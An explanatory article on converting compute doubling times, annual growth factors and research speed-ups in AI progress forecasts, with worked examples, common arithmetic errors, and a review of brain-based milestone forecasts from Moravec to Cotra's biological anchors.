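# Converting hardware doubling times into speed-up factors for AI progress forecasts

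## Doubling times, growth rates and speed-up factors

Forecasts of AI progress often start from a growth rate. The computing power that developers put into the largest AI models has grown roughly exponentially for more than a decade, and an exponential trend is easy to extend. A forecaster counts how many doublings separate today's systems from a level that seems sufficient for a given ability, then multiplies by the doubling time to estimate when that level will be reached. Other forecasts start from how fast researchers work. AI tools now do part of the work of AI research, so the forecaster estimates how much they speed researchers up and infers how much faster AI will improve.

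Converting between doubling times, growth rates and speed-up factors requires no mathematics beyond logarithms, but it needs care. "Computing power is doubling" can refer to several quantities that grow at very different rates. A researcher who works three times as fast may not make three times as many discoveries a year if those discoveries also depend on experiments that run no faster than before.

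### Three ways to state one growth rate

The doubling time T of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double. The annual growth factor g is the number that multiplies the quantity in one year. With T in months, a year holds 12/T doublings, so

g = 2^(12/T), and in the other direction T = 12 / log₂(g).

Forecasters also measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth in OOMs per year is log₁₀(g), or about 3.61/T. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with this rate as its slope.

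| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | OOMs per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.32 | 0.12 | 8.3 years |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 0.20 | 5.0 years |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 0.60 | 1.7 years |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1.06 | 11 months |

A one-month change in doubling time affects the annual growth factor more when the doubling time is short. Going from 18 months to 17 raises the factor from 1.59 to 1.63, while going from 7 months to 6 raises it from 3.3 to 4. The bottom row is OpenAI's figure for the largest training runs of 2012 to 2018.

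### What is doubling

Compute, the field's shorthand for computing power, can mean a quantity or a rate. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* likens the number of operations a task requires to the distance of a trip, whose duration depends on the vehicle. The quantity is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (such as single additions or multiplications), and the rate in FLOP per second. At least five quantities are called computing growth, and their current doubling times range from about five months to more than a decade.

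Transistor density, the subject of Moore's law, now grows slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began volume production with its N2 process around the end of 2025 and plans to start with A14 in 2028. TechNode (2025) reported that A14's logic density will be just over 20% higher than N2's. Over three years that is about 6% a year, a doubling time of roughly 11 years. TSMC (2026) expects the process after A14 to save another 6% of chip area. Growth has also been slow in recent years. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020, though the M1 was ahead of the trend when it appeared, so this comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown.

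The speed of a single processor depends on whether the work can run in parallel. AI chips carry out many multiplications at once, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that their total throughput has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Some of the gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic. Halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, but designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further reductions. With precision held at 16 bits, Epoch AI finds that throughput grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

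Higher throughput does not speed up a chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before. For such a chain, the switching speed of the circuits matters. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* (2019) already attributed performance gains to extra transistors rather than faster clocks. TSMC (2025) promises at most 15% more speed at the same power from N2 to A14, or about 5% a year.

Computation per dollar has recently grown faster than its long-run trend. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years. For the chips that customers actually bought from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year after inflation, which means a doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year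 window with one big product change is a weak basis for a long extrapolation, and the figures come from specification sheets, not measured workloads.

Computation in the largest training runs grows fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models (90% interval: 4 to 6), which means a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the largest known run at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers of closed models disclose little, so the trend rests on limited data after early 2025.

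Part of this growth comes from longer training runs. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, the annual growth factor would fall from 5 to 3.6 (5/1.4), and the doubling time would rise to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. The size of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

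The total stock of AI chips is the broadest measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Buyers therefore acquired two-thirds of the world's AI computing power that year, and because installation takes time, perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times.

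Quarterly sales add to this stock, and the two are easily confused. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" was growing 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months, although it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales since 2022. In October it reported growth of 2.5 times a year, a nine-month doubling time, for sales since 2024. Much of the difference arises because the earlier estimate included 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time gives 35-fold growth and a nine-month doubling time gives 16-fold.

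| Quantity | Annual growth factor | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (logic, N2 to A14) | 1.06 | about 11 years | 0.03 | TechNode |
| Circuit speed at equal power (N2 to A14) | at most 1.05 | about 15 years | 0.02 | TSMC |
| Throughput of one AI chip | 1.6 | 18 months | 0.20 | Epoch AI |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | Epoch AI |
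| AI chip sales per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Total stock of AI chips, 2025 | 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | Epoch AI |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Epoch AI |

A single company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. If a company's computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share of the total grows by a third annually (4/3 ≈ 1.33) and doubles in about two and a half years. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and hold about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only slightly faster than the world total.

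### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation, so counting chips alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an early forecasting model, Epoch AI defines it as the physical computation that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. If new methods need a tenth of the computation that old ones did, one FLOP today counts as ten FLOP of effective compute.

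Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, splits the quantity into three factors:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the training run.

The factors multiply, so their growth rates in OOMs per year add. Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The example below uses 0.4 OOMs a year for algorithmic progress, only to illustrate the method. That figure is a 2022 estimate for computer vision, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78, which Epoch AI used as its baseline.

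| Source of growth | Annual growth factor | OOMs per year | Doubling time on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 | 0.544 | 6.6 months |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49 | 0.173 | 21 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (illustrative) | 2.5 | 0.398 | 9 months |
| Effective compute | 13 | 1.115 | 3.2 months |

The growth factors for spending and computation per dollar multiply to 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 a year, close to the factor of 5 that Epoch observes in training runs. Longer runs don't need a separate row because spending already includes their cost. The combined doubling time comes from adding the reciprocals of the individual doubling times, not the times themselves: 1/6.6 + 1/21 + 1/9 is about 1/3.2, which gives a doubling time of about 3.2 months.

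In this example, better value from chips accounts for less than a sixth of the total, and increased spending for nearly half. Extrapolations therefore depend on how long someone is willing to fund spending that grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

The concept also assumes that the older algorithms would have produced the same ability given enough computation. Davidson lists this assumption among the limits of the framework. If a new method produces an ability that no amount of the old kind of training could have reached, the improvement can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in computation.

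### Labour, research and progress speed-ups

When people say that AI makes AI research "three times faster", they may mean any of three quantities. A bakery whose bakers are trying to improve its bread can illustrate them. The bakers devise recipes, mix test doughs and keep notes, and they bake every test loaf in the shop's one oven. The owner buys them a machine that helps with the recipes, mixing and notes.

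With the machine, the bakers get as much done as they would by doing everything three times as fast without it, a labour speed-up of 3. But the oven is no faster or larger than before, so loaves have to wait and the bakers find good new recipes only 1.5 times as often, a research speed-up of 1.5. The bread also improves because the owner buys better flour every year, which the machine doesn't affect. If recipes and flour each account for half of the usual yearly improvement, the bread now improves 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 times as fast, a progress speed-up of 1.25.

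In AI development, the bakers are the research staff, the oven is experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas), the recipes are algorithms and methods, and the flour is larger training runs. The labour speed-up is how many times faster staff would have to do everything, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The research speed-up is how many times faster algorithms and methods improve, given both labour and computing power. The progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve overall. The bakery's numbers are invented, but a large labour speed-up can shrink in the same way at each stage of AI development.

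### The simplest conversion

If a measure of AI progress doubles every T months and research becomes k times faster, research that took T months now takes T/k months, so the doubling time falls to T/k. Growth in OOMs per year is multiplied by k, and the annual growth factor rises from g to g^k. For example, if algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months and research becomes twice as fast, the doubling time falls to 4.5 months and the annual growth factor rises from about 2.5 to about 6.3.

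The rule holds if research alone sets the pace. Each doubling must take no more research than the one before, and no part of it may wait for chips, factories or money. For algorithms, this is a serious but disputed hypothesis. For effective compute as a whole it plainly fails, because budgets and chip production do not grow twice as fast when researchers find ideas twice as fast. In the example above, a research speed-up of 2 raises the algorithmic term from 0.398 to 0.796 OOMs a year and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The total rises from 1.115 to 1.513 OOMs a year, a progress speed-up of 1.36 if progress follows effective compute. The doubling time falls from 3.2 months to 2.4, whereas T/k would have given 1.6.

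## Common errors in the arithmetic

Even experienced forecasters make mistakes in these conversions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model of when AI would match a leading company's best programmers. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group acknowledged a bug in how its code interpolated research speed-ups. Fixing that bug alone pushed the median forecast about nine months later. All the corrections together moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

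### Multiplying the growth factor by the speed-up

Suppose a quantity doubles every year and its growth becomes three times as fast. Three years of growth now fit into one, so the annual growth factor is 2³ = 8. One error is to multiply the original factor by 3, which gives 6. Another is to multiply the percentage growth rate by 3, which turns 100% into 300%, a factor of 4. This second error is small when growth is slow. An economy that grows 3% a year and then speeds up threefold grows 9.3% a year, close to the 9% that multiplying the percentage gives.

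Multiplying a growth factor by a speed-up is a mistake because the result depends on the unit of time. If a quantity doubles every year and its growth becomes 3 times faster, multiplying the annual factor by 3 gives 6 a year. The equivalent monthly factor is about 1.06, and multiplying that by 3 gives 3.18 a month, which compounds to about a million a year. Raising the factor to the third power gives 8 a year whether one starts from the annual or the monthly factor.

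Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) correctly squared the annual growth factor to represent a doubled rate of progress. Its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development was two years of average 2018–2024 progress within a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year on average in that period, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Doubling the factor to 70 would have described an acceleration of only about 20%, since log 70 / log 35 is about 1.2. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and in April 2026 it clarified that doubling the rate of progress refers to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

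One can also define the speed-up in years, without using growth factors. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast. It explained this as getting the equivalent of the past three years' improvements every year. The answer can still depend on how improvement is measured, but this definition avoids the mistake of tripling an annual growth factor of 2 to get 6, when three years of doubling give 8.

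### Mistaking a head start for a faster pace

A computer 1,000 times as fast as today's is about ten doublings ahead. If speed doubles every 18 months, ten doublings take 15 years, so having that computer now is a 15-year head start. It doesn't make progress 1,000 times faster. Progress at that rate would mean 1,000 years of growth every year, or about 667 doublings, which would multiply computing speed by more than 10^200 in the first year.

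After the jump, growth continues at the old rate unless something else changes. A faster pace has a small effect at first, but the effect grows. If the doubling time falls from 18 months to 9, computers after one year are only 1.6 times as fast as they would have been. After 15 years they are about 1,000 times as fast, which equals the gain from the jump, and the difference keeps growing. Whether AI's help with research produces a single jump or a lasting increase in pace depends largely on whether each advance takes more research than the last.

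A given hardware gain is worth fewer years of progress on a faster trend. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) considered what would happen if new hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper. At the time, the cost of the largest AI experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so developers could afford to continue the trend for only 3.4 to 4.2 more years. At the current doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier training runs, a thousandfold gain is worth 4.3 years, rather than the 15 years it would be worth at a doubling time of 18 months.

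### Extrapolating the wrong series

Frontier training runs grow much faster than computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If they had grown at the same rate as computation per dollar, which increases by a factor of 1.49 a year, they would have grown only about tenfold. A forecaster who inferred the size of training runs from chip prices would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of about 1,000.

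One mistake is to expect everyone's computing power to grow as fast as the frontier's. After five years, a university laboratory with a fixed budget can buy about 7 times as much computation, not the 3,000 times that the frontier's growth rate would suggest. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes mistaking the rapid growth of training runs, which came mostly from companies spending more, for an "AI Moore's Law". Carey's analysis showed that computation per dollar was growing around 4 to 12 times more slowly.

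Growth in model size can also be a poor guide to growth in computation. Under a common scaling rule, developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so computation rises with the square of model size. A model 24 times as large would need 576 times the computation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a 2026 model with a 2028 model 24 times its size, but estimates that computation will rise only 15-fold, from 1.3×10^27 to 2×10^28 FLOP. One reason the increase is smaller is that the larger model won't have enough data to follow the rule.

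### Counting a gain twice

A trend in effective compute already includes better algorithms. Anthropic's factor of 35 a year is the product of three estimates: 4.2 for physical computation, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic calls the last estimate informal. Multiplying the 35 by another 2.8 for algorithmic progress counts that progress twice and gives 98 a year. The error compounds, and after three years the forecast is 22 times too high.

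It is easy to count the same progress twice when using a figure taken from a summary. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected effective compute of about one million times that used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That figure already includes algorithmic progress, so adding a further allowance for better algorithms inflates it. Likewise, the growth of training runs, a factor of 5 a year in physical computation, already includes the effect of cheaper chips. Multiplying it by 1.49 to account for them gives about 7.5, which is too high.

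A less obvious version of the error comes from using the wrong baseline. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also accounts for sparsity, a design in which a model uses only a fraction of its parameters at each step. Compared with a model that uses all of them, the 2026 design is 3 times as efficient and the 2028 design is 6 times as efficient. Efficiency therefore doubles between the two, so a 15-fold increase in compute becomes a 30-fold increase in effective compute. Multiplying 15 by 6 would give 90, which wrongly includes the gain the 2026 model already had. The shortage of data may reduce the 30 to around 20.

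A common error is to apply a speed-up factor to a doubling time that already includes part of the speed-up. Suppose algorithmic efficiency currently doubles every 9 months, and AI tools already make research 1.2 times as fast as it would be without them. Without the tools, the doubling time would be 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 months. If better tools raise the research speed-up to 3, measured against research without AI, the doubling time falls to 10.8/3 = 3.6 months. Dividing the observed 9 months by 3 gives 3 months, which is too short because it counts the existing tools twice.

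### Averaging doubling times

Averaging doubling times from different periods can understate growth. Suppose a quantity doubles every 4 months for six months, then every 12 months for the next six. The first period contains one and a half doublings and the second contains half a doubling, so the quantity grows fourfold over the year, with an effective doubling time of 6 months. Averaging 4 and 12 gives a doubling time of 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of only 2.8. The safe method is to add up the doublings in each period and divide the total time by that sum.

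The average of two doubling times is almost worthless when they are far apart. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that popularised modern deep learning, appeared in September 2012. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and used about 300,000 times as much training computation, according to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). That is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, according to Lohn and Musser (2022), a report also titled *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). So the next doubling took 31 months. The average of 3.4 and 31 months is about 17 months, which would mean roughly 40-fold growth from AlexNet to GPT-3. The actual growth was 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months.

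Even counting doublings can misstate growth when the rates come from separate trend lines through scattered data. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found a doubling time of 3.7 months for notable AI systems from September 2012 to December 2017, and 4.5 months from then until February 2022. For the whole period they found 5.7 months, longer than either, because the two lines don't meet. The first ends near 10^21 FLOP, pulled upward by a few very large systems such as AlphaGo Zero, and the second starts 20 times lower. Adding the doublings from the two lines gives 28, while the single line gives 20, so the sum overstates growth about 300-fold. Forecasters who want the growth over a whole period should therefore fit a single line to all the data in it.

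### Extending a short window

The best-known case is OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018. It estimated the computation used to train 15 prominent AI systems, aiming to be correct within a factor of two or three. OpenAI chose computation per trained model because it expected this to track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data center. The original text, preserved by AI Impacts, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and more than 300,000-fold growth since 2012. An 18-month doubling time, then the usual version of Moore's law, would have given 12-fold growth. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months and compared it with a two-year Moore's law, which gives 7-fold growth.

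Most of this growth came from using more chips at once. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, and large projects two years later used 10 to 100. OpenAI recognised that cost would eventually end such growth, but it thought the trend could last several more years because the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to last five more years.

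Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of keeping up with the trend in training compute. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run of just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, where one petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. They put the price of each at about $450 on Google's cloud, or roughly $450 million for the whole run.

| Date on the 3.4-month trend | Cost of the largest training run | Comparison |
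|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | one year of the Apollo program, at the same share of US output |
| June 2026 | more than US annual output | |

Cheaper chips would have made little difference. The cost of training a single model would pass US output in November 2026 if computation per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The supply of chips would have run out sooner. By Lohn and Musser's rough estimate, a single model would have needed every graphics processor in every data center for three years by the end of 2025.

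Critics noticed the problem within months of OpenAI's post. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and asked when the trend would reach the most that anyone could plausibly pay. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government, spending 1% of national output, would reach its limit in 5 to 6 years, or about 10 if hardware costs fell a thousandfold.

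In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that the fast growth in computation was a reason to think progress might slow soon and leave AI less advanced than enthusiasts expected. Many people had taken the same trend as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner. Garfinkel's reasoning was that people already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken far more computation than they thought, then each increase in computation had produced less improvement, and the growth in computation was harder to sustain. This is a good argument against treating fast growth in an input as good news by itself, though it doesn't settle how much improvement further growth would produce.

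The 3.4-month doubling trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, while the trend predicted 20,000. Lohn and Musser still described the trend as more or less unbroken up to GPT-3, which shows that a model at less than a fifth of the predicted value can look close to the line on a logarithmic chart.

OpenAI's calculation was fine for the years it covered. Sevilla and colleagues, using a larger dataset, estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months for nearly the same period, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Over five years, those bounds imply growth by factors of about 2.8 million and 800, so the data did not support a precise forecast. Later estimates differ widely.

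| Trend | Period | Doubling time | Growth if extended for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prominent systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 205,000 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all notable systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67 times |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 3,100 times |

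Sevilla and colleagues thought that OpenAI had mixed ordinary systems, whose training compute doubled every five to six months, with a few very large ones that companies began to fund in late 2015. The very large systems used far more compute from the start, so a single line through both groups looked steeper than either group's long-run trend.

The slower estimates were also poor guides. The 9.9-month figure was based on 16 systems and came with a warning that the apparent slowdown might be noise. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* described growth as continuing at a reduced rate in the early 2020s and noted signs of weaker demand for the largest models. Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend couldn't last, but they also expected progress to depend much less on massive increases in computation. Developers have instead kept increasing computation about fivefold a year. Part of the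 difference between this rate and the slower estimates comes from the choice of series, since the largest language models of 2018 and 2019 still used much less computation than AlphaGo Zero. From AlphaGo Zero to xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, the largest training run Epoch AI lists, computation grew about 3,000-fold, doubling every 8 months, whereas the 2018 trend would have produced a 170-million-fold increase.

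The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, from February 2025. Lohn and Musser's version of the 3.4-month trend would have reached that size around the start of 2022, three years earlier. By December 2026 the trend would exceed 10^31 FLOP, about 10,000 times the 1.3×10^27 that *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives for the largest runs of 2026.

Today's trend has lasted longer than OpenAI's had in 2018, but it also depends on budgets. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, the successor to a $1 billion training run will cost about $525 billion in five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company investing up to $1 billion can get its chips in about six months. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it needs a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three years to build.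 The company must therefore commit the money well before it knows how well its current models will perform or sell. This makes another five years of growth at the same rate less likely than the straight line on the chart suggests.

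## Dating AI milestones from hardware growth

To date an AI milestone from a trend in computing power, a forecaster must also know how much computing power the milestone requires. Forecasters have tried to estimate that amount since at least 1970, usually starting from the human brain. Most of them assumed that the pace of AI progress depends on hardware, because researchers will find good methods once they have enough computing power to try them. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". But in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

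### The gap and the doublings

The forecaster estimates the computation needed and divides it by the computation available now, which gives a gap G. The number of doublings in that gap, multiplied by the doubling time T, gives the wait:

years until the milestone = T × log₂(G), with T in years.

In the late 1990s, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* put high-end desktop computers at 1,000 MIPS, so the gap was a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. Counting from 1999, a desktop computer would match the brain in 25 years, around 2024, if computing power doubled every 18 months, or in 33 years, about 2032, if it doubled every 24 months.

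| Gap | Doublings | Wait at 18 months | Wait at 24 months | Wait at 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 20 years | 27 years | 5.8 years |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 25 years | 33 years | 7.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 30 years | 40 years | 8.6 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap between available and required computing power, so a tenfold error in the gap adds or removes 3.3 doublings and moves the date by only 5 years at 18 months per doubling. This is why forecasters felt able to use crude estimates of the brain. The estimate still has to be roughly right, because an error of a factor of ten billion moves the date by 50 years. An error in the doubling time carries over in full, so a doubling time that is a third longer makes the wait a third longer.

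### Moravec and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good made an early forecast of this kind in 1970. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Good started from an existing estimate of about 10^12 neurons in the brain, assumed that circuits would keep shrinking, and expected a machine with human-level ability in 1993, give or take ten years.

Moravec's first estimate, from the early 1970s, was about a trillion operations a second, based on a comparison of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach that figure in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, but no such program followed.

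In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. In the sequel, *Robot* (1999), he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the new estimate was 100 trillion operations a second.

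This tenfold increase hardly changed the forecast, because computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s than before. According to Moravec, the first calculation pointed to a $10,000 computer in about 2020 or 2030, and the second to a $1,000 computer by about 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a paper by Moravec, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

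The date also depends on who is buying the hardware. *Mind Children* is often remembered for Moravec's prediction that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second around 2010. Several had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. No human-level AI followed, although Moravec noted that robotics researchers could not use these machines.

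Moravec had some evidence that hardware was holding AI back. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades. When expensive workstations reached 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s, robots began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving long distances at speed. This suggests that more computation helps, but not that matching the brain's computation would be enough.

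The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 2×10^16 operations a second, and in 2001 expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. These figures come from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kurzweil also expected a $1,000 computer to have ten billion times the brain's computing power by 2049, which implies that computing power per dollar would double about every nine months from 2023. In 2023, performing 2×10^16 16-bit operations a second took about twenty Nvidia H100 chips, each of which cost tens of thousands of dollars.

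A single H100 performs about ten times as many operations per second as Moravec later estimated for the brain. But training a leading model takes thousands of these chips running for months. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called the biological anchors report, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra also forecast how much developers would spend on one training run, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

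The anchors are biological quantities that might resemble the amount of computation needed for training. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes how Cotra derived them. The brain has about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each firing about once a second. Counting each firing as one operation gives 10^15 operations a second, though Cotra used 10^16 in several calculations to be cautious. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations, which is the low end of the range. The high end, about 10^50, is the number of operations performed by all animals over evolutionary history. Estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size fall between the two.

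Cotra gave each anchor some weight and arrived at a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 15% chance by 2036. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, still takes its rough central value for the compute requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's report, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

The growth rates affect the dates at least as much as the requirement does. The table below keeps the requirement at 10^36.5 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and starts from the largest known training run, about 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. Computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year in every row. Algorithmic efficiency doubles either every 2.5 years, the midpoint of the two to three years that Yudkowsky attributes to the report, or every nine months, as in the earlier effective-compute example.

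| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Growth in training spending | OOMs per year | Requirement met in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | none | 0.29 | 2056 |
| 2.5 years | 3.5 times a year | 0.84 | 2036 |
| 9 months | none | 0.57 | 2039 |
| 9 months | 3.5 times a year | 1.12 | 2032 |

These rows show that different growth rates can move the date by more than twenty years for the same requirement. None of them is Cotra's forecast, which allowed spending to grow up to a limit. The last row is also unrealistic as a forecast, since developers are unlikely to be able to keep raising their spending that fast until 2032.

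In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible and that current forecasts mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander also argues that, in the report, Cotra foresaw the AI boom and that most of the assumptions its critics attacked have held up. Cotra's expectations have changed too. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI's acceleration of research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

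### The objection that nobody knows the requirement

Yudkowsky's critique is a dialogue in which he also wrote most of his opponents' lines. He argues that when AI reaches human level depends on three things: the computing power available, what researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Yudkowsky therefore considers the date unknowable, however carefully they extrapolate hardware growth.

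Yudkowsky argues that comparison with the brain does not show how much computation human-level AI needs, because machines use computation very differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no reason why matching the brain's computation should be more informative than matching its power supply.

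Yudkowsky imagines Moravec replying that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with as much computation as a brain should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, computers should have matched the vision and agility of spiders, and they had not.

Another reply is that Cotra's model already lets better algorithms reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky doubts that a steady rate of improvement can represent the discovery of new methods. If algorithms had halved the computation needed every two to three years, someone using only 2006 methods could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program, a conclusion Yudkowsky finds absurd. The concept of effective compute has the same weakness.

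A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute a milestone requires can also spread probability over a wide range, such as 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, which spans 86 doublings. At 18 months each, these take 130 years, so the range barely narrows down the date. At the 5.2-month doubling time of recent frontier training runs, they would take 37 years, and training runs have already passed much of the low end. Rapid growth makes an unknown requirement less of a problem, but only while developers can afford to continue it.

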